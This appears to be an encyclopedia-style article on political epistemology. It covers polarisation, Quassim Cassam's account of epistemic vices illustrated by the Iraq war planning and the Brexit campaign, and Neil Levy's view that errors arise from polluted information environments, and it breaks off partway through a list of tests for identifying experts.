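# Political epistemology: the intellectual virtues and vices of citizens, politicians and institutions in polarised publics

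## What political epistemology studies

Political epistemology is the study of how people come to know things, or fail to, in political life. It draws on political philosophy and on epistemology, the theory of knowledge and justified belief. Researchers ask how much voters know and whether they have good reasons for what they believe, how politicians handle evidence, and whether a democracy can decide well when many of its members are ill informed. Political scientists and psychologists supply much of the data.

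The dispute over the 2020 US presidential election is an example of what political epistemology studies. Donald Trump lost and said that fraud was the reason. In the polls that followed, most of his voters agreed with him and very few of Joe Biden's did. Records and recounts can show whether dead people voted, whether machines miscounted, and whether either happened often enough to change the result. The courts and state officials who examined the claims found no fraud on anything like that scale. *Political Epistemology* (Hannon and Woodard, 2025) treats factual disputes like this as more damaging than disputes over values, because citizens who cannot agree on what happened cannot jointly hold an official to account for it.

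The assessment depends largely on whether its subject is a citizen, a politician or an institution. A citizen who believed the fraud story held a false belief, but she may still have been reasonable, depending on what she had read and whom she had grounds to trust. Her neighbour, who thought the count honest, was right, but if he thought so only because his party did, his grounds were no better than hers. Politicians have staff, briefings and direct access to the people who ran the count, so a politician who repeats a rumour after his own advisers have refuted it has done something worse than make a mistake. The field also assesses institutions such as election offices, courts, newspapers and parties. A court may examine the evidence with great care and still leave half the public unconvinced, which raises the question of whether the fault lies with the public, the court or the channels between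 them.

### Old questions, a recent field

Plato complained in the *Republic* that democracy gives power to people who lack the knowledge to use it. John Stuart Mill argued in *On Liberty* that open debate improves citizens' opinions, though elsewhere he proposed extra votes for the educated. Hannah Arendt, in her 1967 essay "Truth and Politics", asked what happens to facts when they conflict with the interests of those in power. John Rawls, in *Political Liberalism*, treated deep disagreement about morals and religion as normal in a free society, and argued that citizens can cooperate fairly without settling which doctrine is true.

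Arendt's essay is the most relevant to the election case. She thought facts about events were fragile, even though anyone can grasp them and they look safer from dispute than the truths of philosophy. An event could always have gone otherwise, so reasoning alone cannot recover it once the witnesses and records are gone. She liked a story about Georges Clemenceau, France's prime minister at the end of the First World War. Asked what historians would say about who was to blame for the war, he replied that he did not know, but that they would not say Belgium had invaded Germany. Outright lying worried Arendt less than what she called "the tendency to transform fact into opinion", a phrase Hannon and Edenberg quote in *A Guide to Political Epistemology*. Through that tendency, people come to treat the number of valid ballots in Georgia as a matter on which everybody is entitled to a view.

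Although its questions are old, the field appeared late, partly because modern epistemologists long concentrated on the solitary thinker. Descartes looked for certainty in his own reasoning, and Locke held that other people's opinions "floating in one's brain" were not knowledge. Social epistemology, the study of how people depend on one another for what they know, developed as a correction. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Epistemology* gives some landmarks: Steve Fuller founded a journal of that name in 1987, Alvin Goldman published a book in 1999 that judged social practices by how reliably they lead people to true beliefs, and Goldman started a second journal, *Episteme*, in 2004. Philosophers now had worked-out theories of testimony, expertise and disagreement, but few applied them to politics. Hannon and Edenberg point out that epistemologists were debating what two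 equally well-placed people should do when they disagree, political philosophers were debating how citizens of different creeds can share a state, and the two groups hardly read each other.

The Brexit vote in June 2016 and Trump's first election that November brought epistemology and political philosophy together. Oxford Dictionaries made "post-truth" its word of the year, and in April 2017 *New Scientist* announced, "Philosophers of knowledge, your time has come." Before then, the few writers who used the term "political epistemology" mostly meant theories that defend democracy on the grounds that it makes good decisions. Within a few years, the term also covered work on fake news, conspiracy theories, echo chambers, distrust of experts and the intellectual character of voters.

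In science studies and critical theory, "political epistemology" also refers to the politics of knowledge production, meaning who decides what counts as knowledge and who benefits from the decision. Michel Foucault wrote of "regimes of truth", by which a society settles who may speak with authority. David Bloor, of the "Strong Programme" in the sociology of science, wanted to explain scientists' beliefs by social causes, whether the beliefs were true or false. Some of these writers doubt that there is any truth apart from such arrangements, and most analytic philosophers disagree with them. But people who don't share that doubt can still ask the same questions, for example by accepting that there is a fact about how many people voted and asking who was allowed to count them.

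### Virtue, vice and ignorance

People describe one another as fair-minded, careful, gullible or pig-headed. Philosophers call such qualities epistemic virtues and vices, where "epistemic" means to do with knowledge, evidence or justified belief. An epistemic virtue is a stable quality that helps its bearer gain, keep or share knowledge, or that expresses a desire for truth. Examples include open-mindedness and intellectual humility, which is the readiness to recognise that one's beliefs may be wrong and one's evidence limited. An epistemic vice, such as dogmatism, gets in the way of knowledge or expresses disregard for it, and its bearer is open to criticism for having it. This last condition excludes traits such as deafness, which can also get in the way of knowledge but which nobody considers a vice. Each definition contains an "or" to allow for rival accounts, some of which look to a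 trait's effects and others to its motives.

Ignorance is different from vice, and it comes in two forms that call for different treatment. Someone who has no idea what share of the US federal budget goes on foreign aid is uninformed, while someone who is sure it is a quarter is misinformed. Hannon and Woodard cite a 2013 survey in which the average answer was a quarter and one respondent in ten said more than half. They put the true share at under 1 per cent. In Britain, a month before the Brexit vote, Leave voters put EU immigrants at 20 per cent of the population, when the real figure was nearer 5 per cent. Hannon and Edenberg consider the misinformed the bigger worry, because people who know they are ignorant can look the matter up, while people who think they know see no need to.

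Surveys blur the line between being uninformed and being misinformed. Hannon and Woodard note that a lucky guess on a multiple-choice test passes for knowledge. By the same reasoning, a wild guess that foreign aid takes up 25 per cent of the budget passes for a false belief, even if the respondent had never thought about foreign aid before the survey. People can also be misinformed without ever encountering misinformation, which is false or misleading content, whether or not anyone means to deceive. For example, years of accurate reports about famine relief could leave a viewer with the wrong idea of what it costs.

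After 2016, many commentators blamed the Brexit vote and Donald Trump's election on the ignorance of the winning side. Losing sides usually explain defeat this way, but the evidence gives the explanation little support. On a 2015 Pew Research Center quiz about current events, Republicans averaged 8.3 correct answers out of 12 and Democrats 7.9.

### What people mean by polarisation

Much of the interest in political error comes from the belief that it is linked to polarisation, a word that has at least five meanings.

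Affective polarisation means that people dislike and distrust the opposing party's supporters more than their own party's. In the 1960s fewer than 5 per cent of American partisans said they would be displeased if their child married someone from the other party. Hannon and Woodard give later figures of 49 per cent for Republicans and 33 per cent for Democrats. Issue polarisation is a growing gap between groups' views on policy. In 1994, 39 per cent of Republicans and 29 per cent of Democrats agreed that stricter environmental laws cost too many jobs and hurt the economy; by 2014 the figures were 59 and 24 per cent, and the gap had grown from 10 points to 35. Social polarisation means that each party's supporters grow more alike in background, for example if nearly all of a country's churchgoers came to support one party and nearly all its unbelievers the other.

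Group polarisation occurs when people who already agree discuss an issue and come away with more extreme views. For example, friends who are mildly annoyed about litter in the park talk it over at dinner and go home wanting litterers banned for good. In belief polarisation, people who disagree move further apart after seeing the same evidence, as when a supporter and an opponent of the death penalty read the same studies of deterrence and each becomes more certain. Some authors, however, use "belief polarisation" to mean group polarisation.

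Arguments go wrong when a writer presents evidence of one kind of polarisation and concludes that there is another. The political scientist Lilliana Mason holds that American voters have grown angrier with each other for reasons almost unrelated to their opinions on the issues. If she is right, figures on mutual dislike are poor evidence of deeper disagreement, and better arguments about tax will do little to reduce the dislike.

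The distance between parties can grow without anyone changing their mind. Imagine four voters who stand at 2, 2, 8 and 8 on a ten-point scale from left to right. If each party has one voter at 2 and one at 8, both parties average 5. If one voter in each party then switches, so that the 2s share one party and the 8s share the other, the averages are six points apart. Political scientists call this sorting, and it is central to a long dispute that Mehlhaff reviews in *Mass Polarization across Time and Space*. Morris Fiorina granted that America's parties had moved apart but attributed most of this to sorting, and so denied that the public had polarised. Alan Abramowitz and Kyle Saunders insisted that it had, but their best evidence was that partisans increasingly agreed with their own side across many issues. Mehlhaff counts both distance between groups and agreement within them as polarisation,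 which makes the dispute look partly verbal. Philosophers and economists also disagree about whether polarisation can be rational, largely because they define it differently, according to Danenberg (2026) in *Bayesian Polarization*.

### How divided people are

Interviewers for the American National Election Studies ask people to rate the parties on a "feeling thermometer" from 0 to 100, where 50 is neutral. Among Americans who identify with a party or lean towards one, the average rating of the opposite party in live interviews fell from 48 in 1978 to 31 in 2016 and 26 in 2024, according to Good Authority's *Americans’ views of the opposite party have declined even further* (2025). People who fill in the questionnaire alone give ratings about 6 to 8 degrees lower. Ratings of one's own party have barely changed since the 1970s.

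The long comparison probably overstates the change. Until 1982 interviewers asked about "Democrats" and "Republicans", and afterwards about "the Democratic Party" and "the Republican Party". The newer wording seems to make people think of leaders and activists, and people rate a rival party lower than they rate its supporters. This change in wording does not affect the drop from 31 to 26. A low rating also falls short of hatred, which the thermometer does not measure. The 2024 vote itself seems to have had little effect on affective polarisation, since the *Election 2024 Report* found no difference between levels before and after it.

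Other democracies show a different pattern. Garzia and Ferreira da Silva (2025), in *In-Party Love, Out-Party Hate, and Affective Polarization in Twelve Established Democracies*, pooled surveys from 143 elections between 1961 and 2022. Ratings of other parties trended down in nine of the twelve countries, but ratings of people's own favourite party trended down in eleven. The gap between the two can therefore stay the same while liking shrinks and dislike grows. Suppose a voter once rated her own party 8 out of 10 and the others 4, and now rates them 6 and 2. She is no more polarised by the usual measure, but relative to the neutral point of 5, her liking has fallen from 3 to 1 and her dislike has risen from 1 to 3. In recent elections in Canada, Greece, Italy, Spain, the United Kingdom and the United States, average dislike outweighed average liking.

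Rankings of countries by affective polarisation deserve more suspicion than trends within countries. Mehlhaff compared five existing datasets, all built from similar surveys by similar methods. Eight of the ten pairs of datasets correlated at less than 0.7, where 1 is perfect agreement, and five correlated at less than 0.5. Researchers have also relied heavily on the United States, which is an unusual case. In the University of Bergen's *Is political polarization dangerous*, Berntzen, co-author of a 2026 experiment in nine democracies, warns that treating the country as the standard model can be misleading.

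The best recent figure on disagreement about facts measures what people think of one another. Shearer (2025) reports in *Most Americans say Republican and Democratic voters cannot agree on basic facts* that 80 per cent of US adults held this view in March 2025. The figure was 81 per cent in 2016, when Pew asked about Trump and Clinton supporters. Dislike of the other party deepened over those years, but this perception did not, perhaps because it was already so widespread. Of those who saw such a divide, 67 per cent said a major reason was that the two sides interpret the same information differently, and 53 per cent said a major reason was that they get different information, with many choosing both.

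### Five explanations of political error

Scholars have gone further than Pew's respondents, offering several explanations that can be applied to the dispute over the 2020 election. Some attribute belief in the fraud story to intellectual vices such as gullibility, dogmatism and carelessness about the truth. Others attribute it to the information environment, in which people who reason no worse than anyone else go wrong because they trust sources that looked trustworthy from their position. Economists point to incentives, since a single vote almost never decides an election and a voter who gets the facts wrong suffers almost no consequences. Theorists of social power argue that prejudice and exclusion determine whose word people believe, so that what some groups know never reaches the rest. Still others focus less on individuals than on the design of institutions, which can pool and correct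 citizens' beliefs or fail to catch their errors.

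## Vices of mind as causes of political failure

Two defence ministers can have the same job, intelligence reports and generals, yet one listens to the generals while the other laughs at them. Philosophers who explain political failure by character argue that when information and incentives are alike, such differences come from the kind of thinker each minister is, and that this can decide how a war goes.

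Quassim Cassam, a British philosopher, has done the most to develop the idea that vices of mind can cause political failure. In *The Anatomy of Vice*, the first chapter of his book *Vices of the Mind* (2019), he grants that a good account of a political disaster will have several parts. But when capable people miss something they could easily have found out, sometimes "the explanation is personal". Tanesini points out in *Blaming the intellectually vicious* (2020) that arrogant and closed-minded people also harm what those around them can know. In *Truth as a Democratic Value*, the American philosopher Michael Lynch defends the view in his title against the common-sense view that truth has little to do with politics. If he is right, a public that stops caring about the truth, or thinks it already has all of it, endangers its own democracy.

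### Cassam's definition of a vice

Cassam defines an epistemic vice as a character trait, attitude or way of thinking that systematically obstructs knowledge and for which a person deserves blame, or at least criticism. He thinks these vices are bad because they obstruct knowledge, so he calls his account obstructivism.

Many philosophers count only character traits as vices, but Cassam also counts attitudes and ways of thinking. A character trait is a stable disposition to act, think and feel in certain ways. Attitudes can be narrower, since a man may despise one colleague without being a contemptuous person. Ways of thinking are things people do, and nearly everyone thinks wishfully now and then. Cassam's broader list suits politics better, because a minister can be arrogant towards generals and humble with economists, and his critics need not show that he is arrogant towards everyone.

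Cassam holds that to know something, a person must believe it with reasonable confidence, the belief must be true, and the confidence must have both a reliable source and a rational basis. A vice can therefore obstruct knowledge by producing false beliefs, by making people too timid to believe what they have good reason to believe, or by leaving them with true beliefs they have no right to be sure of. It can also stop people from gaining, keeping or sharing knowledge. An arrogant inquirer won't learn from others. A gullible intelligence analyst who knows that a country has no banned weapons can lose that knowledge by trusting an obvious fraud. An expert can be so overbearing that nobody listens to her.

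Cassam uses "systematically" to mean that closed-mindedness normally deprives people of knowledge in the world as it is, not that it always does. A closed-minded person may, by luck, ignore a liar.

The last condition excludes mere defects such as deafness. It also means that stupidity is a vice in the sense of foolishness, since a foolish person could have known better, but not in the sense of low intelligence.

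### Bad effects or bad motives?

Cassam's main rivals define vices by motives. They model vice on virtue, which the philosopher Linda Zagzebski traces to a desire for knowledge, or "cognitive contact with reality". On this view, vicious thinkers want the wrong things or don't want the right ones enough. Lazy thinkers, for example, care too little about the truth, and vain thinkers care more about their standing than about the truth. Tanesini locates the fault in people's attitudes to themselves. Simion (2024), in *Tanesini on truth and epistemic vice*, lists these attitudes as fatalism, self-satisfaction, narcissistic infatuation and self-abasement, and objects that something outside the person's mind must help to explain why vices are bad.

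Cassam doubts that motives are what make a trait an intellectual vice. A closed-minded person may be as passionate about knowledge as anyone but pursue it badly, and foolish people have no motive peculiar to foolishness. The philosopher Charlie Crerar has also argued that people can be intellectually vicious even if they want knowledge, although he criticises theories based on effects as well.

The two theories differ on the case of a woman who grew up with a domineering, know-it-all father and resolved never to be like him. Whenever she feels sure of something, she thinks of him and backs down, so she gives up good beliefs too easily and is slow to form new ones. Dolin (2025), in *Against obstructivism*, uses people like her to argue that obstructing knowledge is not enough to make a trait a vice. Her habit systematically deprives her of knowledge, but she means well, so on a motivational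 account she has no vice. Dolin agrees, and thinks she needs gentle guidance rather than blame or criticism.

Cassam could reply that his definition already requires the person to deserve criticism, so if she deserves none, she has no vice. Dolin answers that people deserve criticism for a vice because the vice is bad, not the other way round. If vices were bad because they obstruct knowledge, she ought to deserve criticism too. A better reply is that she does deserve a little. Cassam counts underconfidence as a vice, and he says the criticism a vice merits can be mild. A friend who told her "you give in too easily" would be criticising her, kindly and fairly.

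Dolin also argues that a trait can be a vice without obstructing knowledge. One example, borrowed from Crerar, is people who fill their heads with celebrity gossip or sports trivia. They gain plenty of knowledge, yet they deserve criticism for neglecting what matters. Dolin concedes that Cassam could meet this case by saying that vices obstruct *valuable* knowledge. He puts more weight on cases where people can only wait. Someone who fumes because her test results have not arrived is intellectually impatient, but her fuming doesn't keep her from learning anything, because the results aren't available yet.

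Cassam can answer by pointing to the word "systematically". He is judging the trait, and an impatient person will skip steps and jump to conclusions on the many occasions when there is something to learn. This answer works less well for Dolin's other example, people who feel no wonder about things they can never know. If they are curious about everything else, their indifference does not keep them from knowing anything they otherwise could, and Cassam would have to deny that it is a vice.

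Dolin himself suggests that bad effects or bad motives may each be enough to make a trait a vice. Matthews (2026), in *Knowing How to be Vicious*, thinks both effects-based and motives-based accounts are too narrow because they overlook the practical know-how that people can acquire by exercising a vice. For example, a politician who never gives a straight answer may become skilled at evading questions.

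To apply a motivational account of vice to a minister, a critic must know what the minister wanted, but on Cassam's account she can begin with how the minister treated people who knew more than he did.

### Four political vices

**Intellectual arrogance** is a dismissive attitude to other people's views that rests on a sense of one's own superiority. The opposing virtue is intellectual humility. Aberdein explains in *Populism and the Virtues of Argument* (2020) that Tanesini distinguishes arrogance from haughtiness, which is thinking that one speaks with special authority. Arrogant people think they owe nobody an account of what they say, as if saying it made it true. Lynch worries most about arrogance that a group shares, and in *Know-It-All Society* (2019) he describes political tribes whose members believe they have nothing to learn from the other side.

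Accusations of arrogance can come from any political side. After the 2019 British general election, former Labour voters in focus groups called the party arrogant for resisting the Brexit result. Aberdein quotes one who took Labour's message to be "it's the adults talking now, leave the table".

The philosopher Heather Battaly defines **closed-mindedness** as an unwillingness or inability to engage seriously with relevant intellectual options. She treats dogmatism as the kind that protects beliefs a person already holds. Cassam (2017), in *Vice Ontology*, doubts that the distinction is so clear, since someone who ignores all the evidence on one side of a question has probably already made up his mind. The psychologist Arie Kruglanski connects closed-mindedness with a "need for closure", a desire for any firm answer rather than confusion. People can also want a particular answer, and according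 to Cardiff University's *How Closed-Mindedness Obstructs Effective Inquiry*, President George W. Bush showed both desires before the Iraq war.

The opposing virtue is open-mindedness, which does not require people to reopen every question. Cassam refuses to debate Holocaust deniers and sees no vice in this, because his belief that the Holocaust happened rests on evidence and the testimony of reputable historians. He calls this tenacity. In Battaly's terms, Holocaust denial is not a relevant option. But dogmatists also think the options they ignore are irrelevant, so an observer has to look at the evidence to tell tenacity from dogmatism.

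**Epistemic insouciance** is Cassam's own term for not much caring whether one's beliefs fit the facts or have good evidence behind them (*Epistemic Insouciance*, 2018). He builds on Harry Frankfurt's essay *On Bullshit*, which argues that liars have to keep track of the truth because they are trying to lead people away from it, while bullshitters don't care whether what they say is true or false. Cassam adds that bullshit is the main product of insouciance. In 2018 Donald Trump made claims to Justin Trudeau, then Canada's prime minister, about America's trade deficit with Canada, and later boasted that he had had no idea whether they were right. By Frankfurt's test, the claims would have been bullshit even if they had been correct. The opposing virtue is conscientiousness about evidence.

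**Wishful thinking** is thinking influenced more by a person's desires than by logic or evidence. A wishful thinker may care a great deal about the truth and still get it wrong because he cares so much about how things turn out. Unlike an insouciant politician, who hasn't checked whether his plan will work, a wishful one has looked into it and concluded that it will because he wants it to. The opposite virtue has no agreed name, but intellectual honesty with oneself comes close.

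### Planning for Iraq

Cassam's main political example is the American planning for the 2003 invasion of Iraq. He takes the facts from *Fiasco*, a history by the journalist Thomas Ricks, and says he is using them to illustrate a kind of explanation, not to settle what went wrong. *Epistemic Vices and Conspiracy Theories* (2018), published on the Blog of the APA, makes the firmer claim that no serious account of the failed planning can leave out the planners' intellectual vices.

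General Eric Shinseki, the army's chief of staff, was among the senior officers who argued that the United States would need at least 300,000 troops to pacify Iraq. Donald Rumsfeld, the defence secretary, and his deputy Paul Wolfowitz thought they knew better. Cassam reports that they insisted on fewer than 40,000. The invading force was much larger than that, but still far short of Shinseki's number. Wolfowitz called estimates of several hundred thousand "wildly off the mark" and said it was not credible that keeping order would take more soldiers than the invasion. His argument sounds reasonable only if one assumes, as senior officials did, that Iraqis would welcome the Americans and that local security forces would help them. Rumsfeld said "Stuff happens" about the looting that broke out in Baghdad, which the army lacked the means to stop.

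Ricks called the Iraq war's architects arrogant, "impervious to evidence" and unable to deal with mistakes. Cassam's account shows how such vices could have led them to send too few troops. General Shinseki may have known roughly how many troops the occupation would take, but when he tried to share that knowledge, Rumsfeld dismissed it because he put military dissent down to ignorance. Rumsfeld also named Shinseki's successor 14 months before the general was due to retire. Arrogance explains why the advice had no effect, while wishful thinking explains why the lower number looked right to begin with. A reviewer in the New Statesman (2019) found this explanation more useful than assuming that everyone in the Bush administration was a liar or a fool.

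Structural explanations, which the philosopher Sally Haslanger defends in general terms, compete with Cassam's. They explain what people do by the positions they occupy. Rumsfeld ran a department with its own traditions and links to arms manufacturers, and these limited what he could do. Cassam replies that they can't explain why he dismissed the army's advice, since one would expect a defence secretary to take it more seriously than most people would. The dispute depends largely on whether someone else in the same post would have listened. Cassam finds it implausible that just anyone in the post would have acted as Rumsfeld did, but he offers no comparison with other defence secretaries.

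Confirmation bias, the tendency to favour evidence for what one already thinks, better explains another error, the official intelligence estimate that Iraq had weapons of mass destruction. A Senate committee found that analysts had accepted information that fitted this view more readily than information that contradicted it. When UN inspectors found no active weapons programmes, many analysts thought it didn't matter much. Everyone is prone to this bias, so we can infer little from it about the analysts' character. Cassam suggests that it may still count as a vice if people can learn to correct it. He also points out that it does not explain Rumsfeld's treatment of Shinseki.

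Ricks himself spread the blame widely. According to *Iraq the March of Folly*, a Brookings review of his book *Fiasco*, the debacle has "a thousand fathers", among them Democrats in Congress who failed to oversee the administration and newspapers that failed to question its case for war. Officials also failed to share information within the government, a problem that a humbler defence secretary would not have fixed by himself. An article in The New York Review of Books describes how Paul Bremer, who ran the civilian occupation, secretly asked for 30,000 more soldiers without telling the American commander in Iraq or the national security adviser.

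Another rival explanation appeals to ideology and political interest. Rumsfeld was committed to smaller, faster forces, and a high estimate of troop numbers would have made the war harder to sell. On this view, officials had reasons to resist Shinseki's estimate that were unrelated to how well they listened.

Masakayan (2024) argues in *Socio-structural explanations can support, rather than undermine, vice epistemology* that an account of social structures can strengthen an account of vices. For instance, a department that promotes agreeable officers and sidelines critics makes it easy for an arrogant minister to stay arrogant.

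### Brexit and Boris Johnson

Cassam's first examples of epistemic insouciance came from the campaign to take Britain out of the European Union. Michael Gove, a government minister, told an interviewer that people in the country "have had enough of experts". Arron Banks, who helped fund the Leave campaign, said that the Remain campaign had offered "fact, fact, fact, fact, fact" and failed to connect with people emotionally. Boris Johnson had made his name as a journalist with comic and untrue stories about the EU, and he laughed when others showed that they were false. He drafted an article supporting Remain before he came out for Leave in the *Daily Telegraph*.

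The evidence against Gove is weaker than it looks. Aberdein shows that Gove's sentence went on to specify experts from organisations with acronyms who claim to know what is best, "getting it consistently wrong". Someone who cares about evidence could make that complaint about the record of particular forecasters. Cassam quoted only the first half of the sentence, relying on a newspaper that had also left out the rest. Aberdein remarks that this looks rather like epistemic insouciance on Cassam's part.

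Johnson is a harder case because the same conduct fits different states of mind, a difficulty Cassam raises in *Politicians, Boris Johnson and Intellectual Vices*, an article for The Philosophers' Magazine. A politician who tells every audience what it wants to hear may be indifferent to the truth, or he may be a cynic who knows what wins votes. The cynic doesn't mind if his promises are false, but he cares very much about knowing what the public thinks. Kenyon and Saul, in *Bald-Faced Bullshit and Authoritarian Political Speech*, also find it hard to fit Johnson and Trump into the usual philosophical categories, since both often seem not even to bother making their falsehoods plausible.

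### Responsibility for a vice one never chose

It may seem unfair to blame people for vices they did not choose. Zagzebski, following Aristotle, holds people responsible for their virtues and vices because they acquire them through training, habit and imitation. That may be how people become open-minded, but few need practice to become arrogant. Cassam therefore distinguishes responsibility for acquiring a vice from responsibility for keeping it, which he calls revision responsibility. A man who became dogmatic as a child, through no fault of his own, is responsible for his dogmatism now if he can change it.

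Changing a trait does not have to be easy or immediate. Nobody can stop being arrogant just by deciding to, but people can change many of their traits indirectly by changing what they do, which Tanesini calls managerial control. A minister who knows that he bullies his advisers could ask them for written objections and answer each one, and with practice his attitude may change too. Cassam does not count changes that come from outside a person's own thinking, so a pill that cured insomnia would not make sleeplessness a vice.

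If the minister doesn't know that he is arrogant, he can hardly work on it. But his ignorance may be his own fault, for instance if he dismisses everyone who tries to tell him. Cassam accepts that in some such cases the person is still to blame.

Battaly's example of a young man in Pakistan's Swat valley is more difficult. The Taliban indoctrinated him into dogmatism, and those around him reinforce it every day. He did not choose it, and in practice he probably can't change it. Cassam would not blame the young man but thinks criticism is still appropriate, because the dogmatism is part of the kind of thinker he is and reflects badly on him. Short-sightedness does not reflect on anyone in this way. Tanesini explains the difference using the philosopher David Shoemaker's idea that a quality belongs to a person's deeper self if it shapes, and fits with, what she cares about and the values she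 endorses.

Battaly presses the point with the case of a woman who sincerely believes in racial equality but has an unconscious bias against some groups. If the bias reflects badly on her, it is hard to say why a cognitive impairment does not. If it doesn't, Cassam cannot blame her for it, since he thinks people are to blame only for what also reflects badly on them. Tanesini drops that restriction. On her view, the woman is to blame for her bias because she can take steps against it, even though it conflicts with her values. The young man in the Swat valley is in the opposite position, since his dogmatism reflects on him but he can't control it. Klijnman (2025), in *Maintaining Reprehensibility for Epistemic Vice*, proposes treating implicit bias as conduct for which people are responsible, but not as a vice.

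Politicians rarely have the young man's excuse. Rumsfeld may never have chosen to be arrogant, but senior officers told him he was wrong, and he could have heard them out.

### Cassam's second thoughts

Cassam has since become more sceptical about explaining politics by vice. In *Some Vices of Vice Epistemology*, Cassam (2022) warns that a focus on vices can hide other causes, and that the conduct the critic wants to explain may not be faulty. His main example is parents who hesitate to vaccinate their children. A philosopher who calls them gullible without finding out how they see their own lives shows a vice of her own, which he calls insensitivity. In later articles he urges critics to try to understand people's motives before accusing them.

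Dolin thinks this advice is hard to reconcile with obstructivism, because if motives have no bearing on what makes a trait a vice, good motives should not protect anyone from the charge. One answer is that motives can be evidence of whether someone has the vice. A mother who distrusts a vaccine because doctors have lied to her before is responding to her experience. A critic who learns this has reason to doubt that she is gullible, however gullibility is defined.

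In *When is bullshit real bullshit?* (2026), published in the Dublin Review of Books, Cassam argues that progressives who dismissed Johnson and Trump as bullshitters excused themselves from explaining why so many people voted for them. His example is the Leave campaign's slogan that Britain sent the EU £350 million a week, which was the gross figure. The net figure was closer to £175 million. Dominic Cummings, one of the campaign's leaders, said the campaign used the gross figure to start an argument, because he expected most voters to think even the net figure too high. People who plan this carefully are not being casual about facts. Cassam also doubts that anyone, perhaps including Johnson, can be sure whether Johnson believed his 2019 claim to have an "oven ready" Brexit deal.

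These doubts count most against vice explanations of what politicians say, because a false statement can serve a politician's interests whether or not he believes it. His actions can be better evidence of his beliefs. Cassam holds that people who believe something are prepared to rely on it when deciding how to act, and the Bush administration relied on its forecast of an easy occupation. It sent too few troops to keep order, which damaged its own project. Officials who privately expected chaos would have had strong reasons to plan for it.

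Cassam's criticism is therefore weaker against the case of Iraq than against that of Brexit, even if ideology and interests played a role in both. The administration welcomed the low estimate because it wanted a quick, cheap war, but that motive does not explain why officials trusted the estimate after the army's chief of staff had told them it was wrong. Wishful thinking and arrogance help to explain their trust.

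Ordinary citizens, unlike politicians, seldom have advisers whose advice they can ignore. Most of what they believe about politics comes from people they have never met, and they may go wrong by trusting the wrong people without being more arrogant or careless than their neighbours. Levy (2023) offers this alternative to explanations based on vice in *It's Our Epistemic Environment, not Our Attitude Toward Truth, that Matters*.

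## Bad information environments as causes of error

In *Bad Beliefs*, Levy (2022) argues that most people who reject climate science, vaccines or evolution reason about as well as people who accept the science, but start from worse sources. He uses a case like that of a tourist who gets lost because pranksters have altered the map she picked up at the tourist office. She read the map correctly and had no reason to suspect it, so there was nothing wrong with her reasoning.

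Neil Levy, a philosopher at Macquarie University and Oxford, calls a belief bad if it conflicts with what the relevant authorities think and people hold it even though the evidence, or the authorities' view, is widely available. He used to attribute such beliefs to failures of reason, but changed his mind while writing *Bad Beliefs* during the Covid lockdowns.

### Levy's argument

Levy begins with how little anyone knows at first hand. During the pandemic most people knew that a virus was the cause, but few could have said what a virus is. Many people who accept evolution misunderstand how it works. Scientists, too, take other people's results on trust outside their own specialisms. Levy doesn't think this reliance on others is a weakness. Someone who only knows whom to ask can do better than someone who has read a little, because she changes her mind when the experts change theirs. Voters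 do something similar when they take their lead from a party instead of studying its policies.

People need ways of choosing whom to trust, so they give more weight to those who seem competent and well-meaning, and to views that many others share. Levy counts these cues as higher-order evidence, which is evidence about how reliable other evidence is or how other people have responded to it. If every doctor a woman knows vaccinates their children, she has a reason to think the vaccine is safe, even if she has never read a trial. Levy also argues that it makes sense to favour our own side, because people who share our values are less likely to exploit us. Silence can be evidence too. If none of our friends worries about the climate, that gives us some reason not to worry either.

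Some philosophers distrust beliefs that people form this way, because they think social approval has no bearing on whether a belief is true. Levy replies that other people's agreement is evidence for a belief.

The same habits lead different people to different conclusions. American liberals tend to trust scientists, while conservatives hear a different message from Republican politicians and the apparent experts on Fox News. In a 2017 Pew survey that Levy cites, 58 per cent of Republicans and people leaning Republican said that colleges and universities had a negative effect on the country, compared with 19 per cent of Democrats and people leaning Democratic. Hardly anyone in either group has checked the physics. The argument also fits the two neighbours who disagreed about the 2020 election, if each believed the sources they trusted.

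If people's intellectual habits are sound, their errors must come from the information they have to work with. Levy calls an information environment polluted when the signs of expertise no longer match real expertise. He doesn't oppose teaching critical thinking, but he expects it to achieve little while those signs are misleading, so he would repair the environment first.

### Is it reasonable to trust one's own side?

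Regina Rini had already defended partisan trust in her 2017 paper "Fake News and Partisan Epistemology". Members of a party usually share many values. People think their own values are right, so they have some reason to think that others who share those values are good judges of questions that depend on them. Many political questions depend on values, such as whether a senator's remark was cruel or which of ten scandals matters most. A partisan can therefore reasonably trust what her own side says somewhat more than what others say.

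In a review of *Bad Beliefs*, Worsnip (2022) asks why people should trust those like themselves so much more than everyone else. Climate change deniers know that many people disagree with them. Politicians exploit their own supporters too, and a sincere friend can be wrong. If a denier had grown up in another town, the people like her would have believed something else, and growing up among one group doesn't make that group more reliable. Worsnip suggests that people who can't tell which of two conflicting sources is better should perhaps suspend judgement. That would excuse someone for not believing that humans are warming the planet, but not for being sure that they aren't.

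In *Response to Commentators*, Levy answers a related objection by arguing that an ordinary conservative has good reason to think the politicians and journalists she trusts have heard from real experts, and that she would become less confident if people she trusted began to dissent. This shows that her belief is more than tribal loyalty, but not why she is right to give so little weight to the dissent of nearly all climate scientists. Worsnip's objection therefore still holds against confident denial. Rini's argument can't supply the missing justification, because shared values are little help in measuring temperatures or counting ballots.

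### Bubbles and echo chambers

The philosopher C. Thi Nguyen distinguishes two kinds of bad information environment that people often confuse. In an epistemic bubble, other voices are missing, often by accident, as when all of a man's friends read the same newspaper. In an echo chamber, members may hear many outside voices but have learned in advance to distrust them.

Suppose a voter believes an election was fraudulent because nobody she follows has mentioned the recounts. She is in a bubble, and a friend can help her by telling her about them. Her cousin has heard about every recount and court ruling, but his favourite broadcaster warned him long ago that the judges and election officials were part of the fraud. Each new ruling is what he expected, so more information may only make him surer. He needs a reason to trust someone outside his circle before he can treat the rulings as evidence.

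Bob Inglis, a former Republican congressman, partly credits his acceptance of climate science to visits to American bases in the Antarctic, where scientists showed him the evidence. Levy thinks the evidence mattered, but that living close to the scientists probably helped too, because Inglis came to trust them.

It is hard to tell whether one is in an echo chamber. Simpson and Handfield (2025), in *Against Radical Epistemic Environmentalism*, point out that sensible people also discount a source because of what it believes. Few of us would take investment advice from a man who thinks lizard people run the world. The cousin discounts judges in the same way, and he is wrong because the judges were reliable.

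### Tests for judging experts

If laypeople could reliably pick out the real experts, they could find their own way out of a bad environment. Alvin Goldman and Elizabeth Anderson are among the philosophers who have proposed tests for this, and Levy finds that the proposals largely agree on five:

- **Credentials.** An expert has a relevant doctorate and has published peer-reviewed research. Anderson gives extra weight to researchers whose peers honour and often cite them.
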